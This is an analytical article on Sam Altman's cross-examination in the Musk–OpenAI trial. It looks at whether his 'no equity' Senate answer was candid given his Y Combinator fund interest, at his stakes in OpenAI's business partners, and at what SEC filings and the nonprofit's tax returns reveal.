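Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. He then listed former colleagues who had accused Altman of dishonesty, before turning to the 2023 Senate hearing. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo complained Altman had told senators he had no equity in OpenAI without disclosing an indirect interest.

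That interest came through a Y Combinator fund that held a stake in OpenAI. Altman was a limited partner in the fund, meaning he had put in money and shared in the gains but did not manage the investments. According to the news site AIChief, Altman conceded that he had not mentioned the interest to the Senate, but said it was "well understood" what being "a passive owner of many venture funds" means. Molo then asked whether Altman had thought Senator Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

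AIChief rewrites other outlets' reports, so the exact wording may be unreliable. The main point is well supported, because Bloomberg also reported that Altman confirmed the indirect interest in court.

Altman had acknowledged the Y Combinator interest at a public conference in June 2023, and some sites had written about it before the trial. Some coverage still made it sound like a new admission. Tech Brew wrote that Altman had told the Senate he had no equity stake when "it now appears, he did". One of the earlier articles, Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*, also said that Altman had owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. That fund invests in other companies, so owning it would not have given him equity in OpenAI.

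Altman's lawyers responded to the cross-examination in a legal brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. The phrase covered all of Molo's questioning, but it fits the point about Y Combinator poorly because Altman had confirmed those facts himself. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, reminded jurors during the questioning that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

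### Was "no equity" a fair answer?

In Altman's defense, someone who says they have no equity in a company usually means that they own no shares in it and have been promised none. An investor in a venture fund owns part of the fund, but normally can't vote or sell the shares the fund holds. Kennedy had asked about money in the context of Altman's job, which did give him a small salary and no shares. Altman also spoke publicly about the indirect interest soon afterwards, which suggests he wasn't planning to hide it.

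The case against Altman is that most people who heard "I have no equity in OpenAI" would have concluded that he did not stand to gain from its success. Senators had good reason to want to know whether he did, because he was asking Congress to regulate his own industry. Kennedy then asked "Really?", which gave Altman an easy chance to mention the fund. Altman's defence that passive fund ownership is well understood works for venture capitalists, but a senator could not be expected to guess that he had money in a fund that owned part of OpenAI.

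Both arguments are reasonable because they address different questions. Altman's statement was accurate about shares in his own name but incomplete about whether he could profit from OpenAI. The dispute is more about his candour than about a crime, because US perjury law depends mainly on literal truth. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads by implication.

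How much the omission matters depends partly on the size of the interest. Altman called it "immaterial" in 2023 and "tiny" in 2026, but even a small share of OpenAI could be worth a lot of money. Musk's lawsuit concerned a business worth more than $850 billion, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. At that value, a 0.01% interest would be worth $85 million, about 200 times Altman's total reported pay over nine years. The 0.01% is only an illustration, and his real share could be much smaller or larger.

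The jury had to decide Musk's claims about the charity, so its verdict could not settle whether the Senate answer was fair. WIRED thought Musk had probably sued too late to win. OpenAI has kept its new structure. Altman was still chief executive in the autumn, and the nonprofit still controlled the company in December.

### Companies that do business with OpenAI

Altman's investments in OpenAI's business partners are much larger than any amount on the tax returns. Molo showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI and their values at the end of 2025. The holdings totaled more than $2 billion, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

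The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman had put $375 million into Helion in one funding round in 2021, GeekWire reported. In 2024 OpenAI agreed a deal that would let it buy Helion's power if the technology works, though Helion does not yet sell electricity. The document also listed a $633 million stake in a financial software company, presumably Stripe, in which Altman testified that he had about $600 million. He also confirmed investing in Reddit and the chip maker Cerebras, which both have deals with OpenAI.

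A contract with OpenAI could raise the value of any of these companies, so Altman could gain from OpenAI's decisions without receiving pay or shares from it. He told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. According to the nonprofit's 2024 return, directors and officers report possible conflicts every year, and an audit committee of independent directors oversees the conflict-of-interest policy. The return does not show what Altman disclosed or which decisions he stayed out of.

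OpenAI again answered "No" to the return's questions about insider deals. Those questions do not cover the for-profit's contracts, so the answers do not contradict the court document.

During the trial, the House oversight committee asked Altman for information about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his investments before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

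### What an S-1 would add

In June 2026, OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft S-1, the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Companies can keep the document private during the early rounds of SEC review, but must publish it at least 15 days before they start their roadshow, the meetings where they promote the shares to investors.

OpenAI seems to be in no hurry to reach that stage. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman has ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026.

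A public S-1 would have to cover three subjects that matter here:

| Subject | What the SEC's rules require | How it differs from Form 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | A breakdown of the chief executive's pay, however low it is | Form 990 requires a breakdown for Altman only if his total exceeds $150,000 |
| Share ownership | The shares that each director and top executive beneficially owns | Form 990 has no such table |
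| Deals with insiders | Most deals above $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest, direct or indirect | Form 990 asks about the nonprofit's deals, not the for-profit's |

The pay rules would also give a clearer picture of equity awards, because a company has to report a stock award at its estimated fair value in the year of the grant, even if the executive has to meet future conditions to keep it. Form 990 includes nothing at that stage for profits interests or awards tied to performance targets.

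The ownership table might still leave out Altman's interest through Y Combinator. Under the SEC's rules, a person beneficially owns shares if they can vote or sell them, and a passive investor in a fund usually can do neither. An S-1 could therefore correctly list Altman as owning no shares even though he stood to gain from the fund's stake.

The rules on insider deals could require further disclosures. Helion's power agreement with OpenAI is an obvious candidate because Altman has a large stake in Helion. Deals with companies in which he has a smaller stake might not be disclosed, because the rules generally exempt those where an insider's only interest is owning less than 10% of the other company.

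### "This big trust-destroying thing"

Vanity Fair interviewed Altman on 11 September 2026 and published the interview on 5 October. He again said that he held no direct equity in OpenAI, and described his Y Combinator interest as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", Dina reported. The magazine disclosed during the interview that its parent company has a content deal with OpenAI.

Altman now called the decision not to take equity a mistake. He said most people do not think about the world that way, and that having no equity had become "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing". In 2019, he had thought having no ownership interest would help keep him aligned with OpenAI's mission.

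His explanation is plausible. People can easily see why a chief executive who owns shares wants the company to grow. If he owns none, people look for another motive, and in Altman's case they found the Y Combinator fund and the investments in OpenAI's partners. But Altman's account leaves out his own part in the problem. He had repeatedly answered questions about his motives with "no equity", and later reports of indirect interests made that answer look less complete.

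He also said that he used to be very motivated by money but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true". Paul Graham had suggested the same motive in 2023. Altman added that he had the most interesting and impactful job in the world and wanted to leave a mark.

Altman said in December 2024 that he wished he had taken a little equity. By 2026 he wished that he had "just taken the stock", in Dina's paraphrase. Dina did not report any plan for a new grant.

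### The 2025 return

On 1 December 2026, the *New York Times* reported on the nonprofit's 2025 return, the first to cover the restructuring. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million. At the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the for-profit and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

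In the early coverage, neither the Slashdot extract nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) mentions Altman's pay for 2025. The latest available figure is still $113,674, for 2024.

His row in the new return will show whether OpenAI still pays him about California's minimum exempt salary. The state's minimum wage was $16.50 an hour in 2025, which makes the minimum salary $68,640, so column E should be close to that amount. The row will also show whether column F fell back or stayed near $48,036. A one-off benefit would probably disappear in 2025, while a more expensive health plan would not.

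The return also allows a rough estimate of what Altman missed by not receiving shares. If the nonprofit's $140.2 billion of equity was still about 26% of the for-profit at the end of 2025, the company was worth about $540 billion. The 7% stake that Bloomberg's sources described in 2024 would have been worth about $38 billion.
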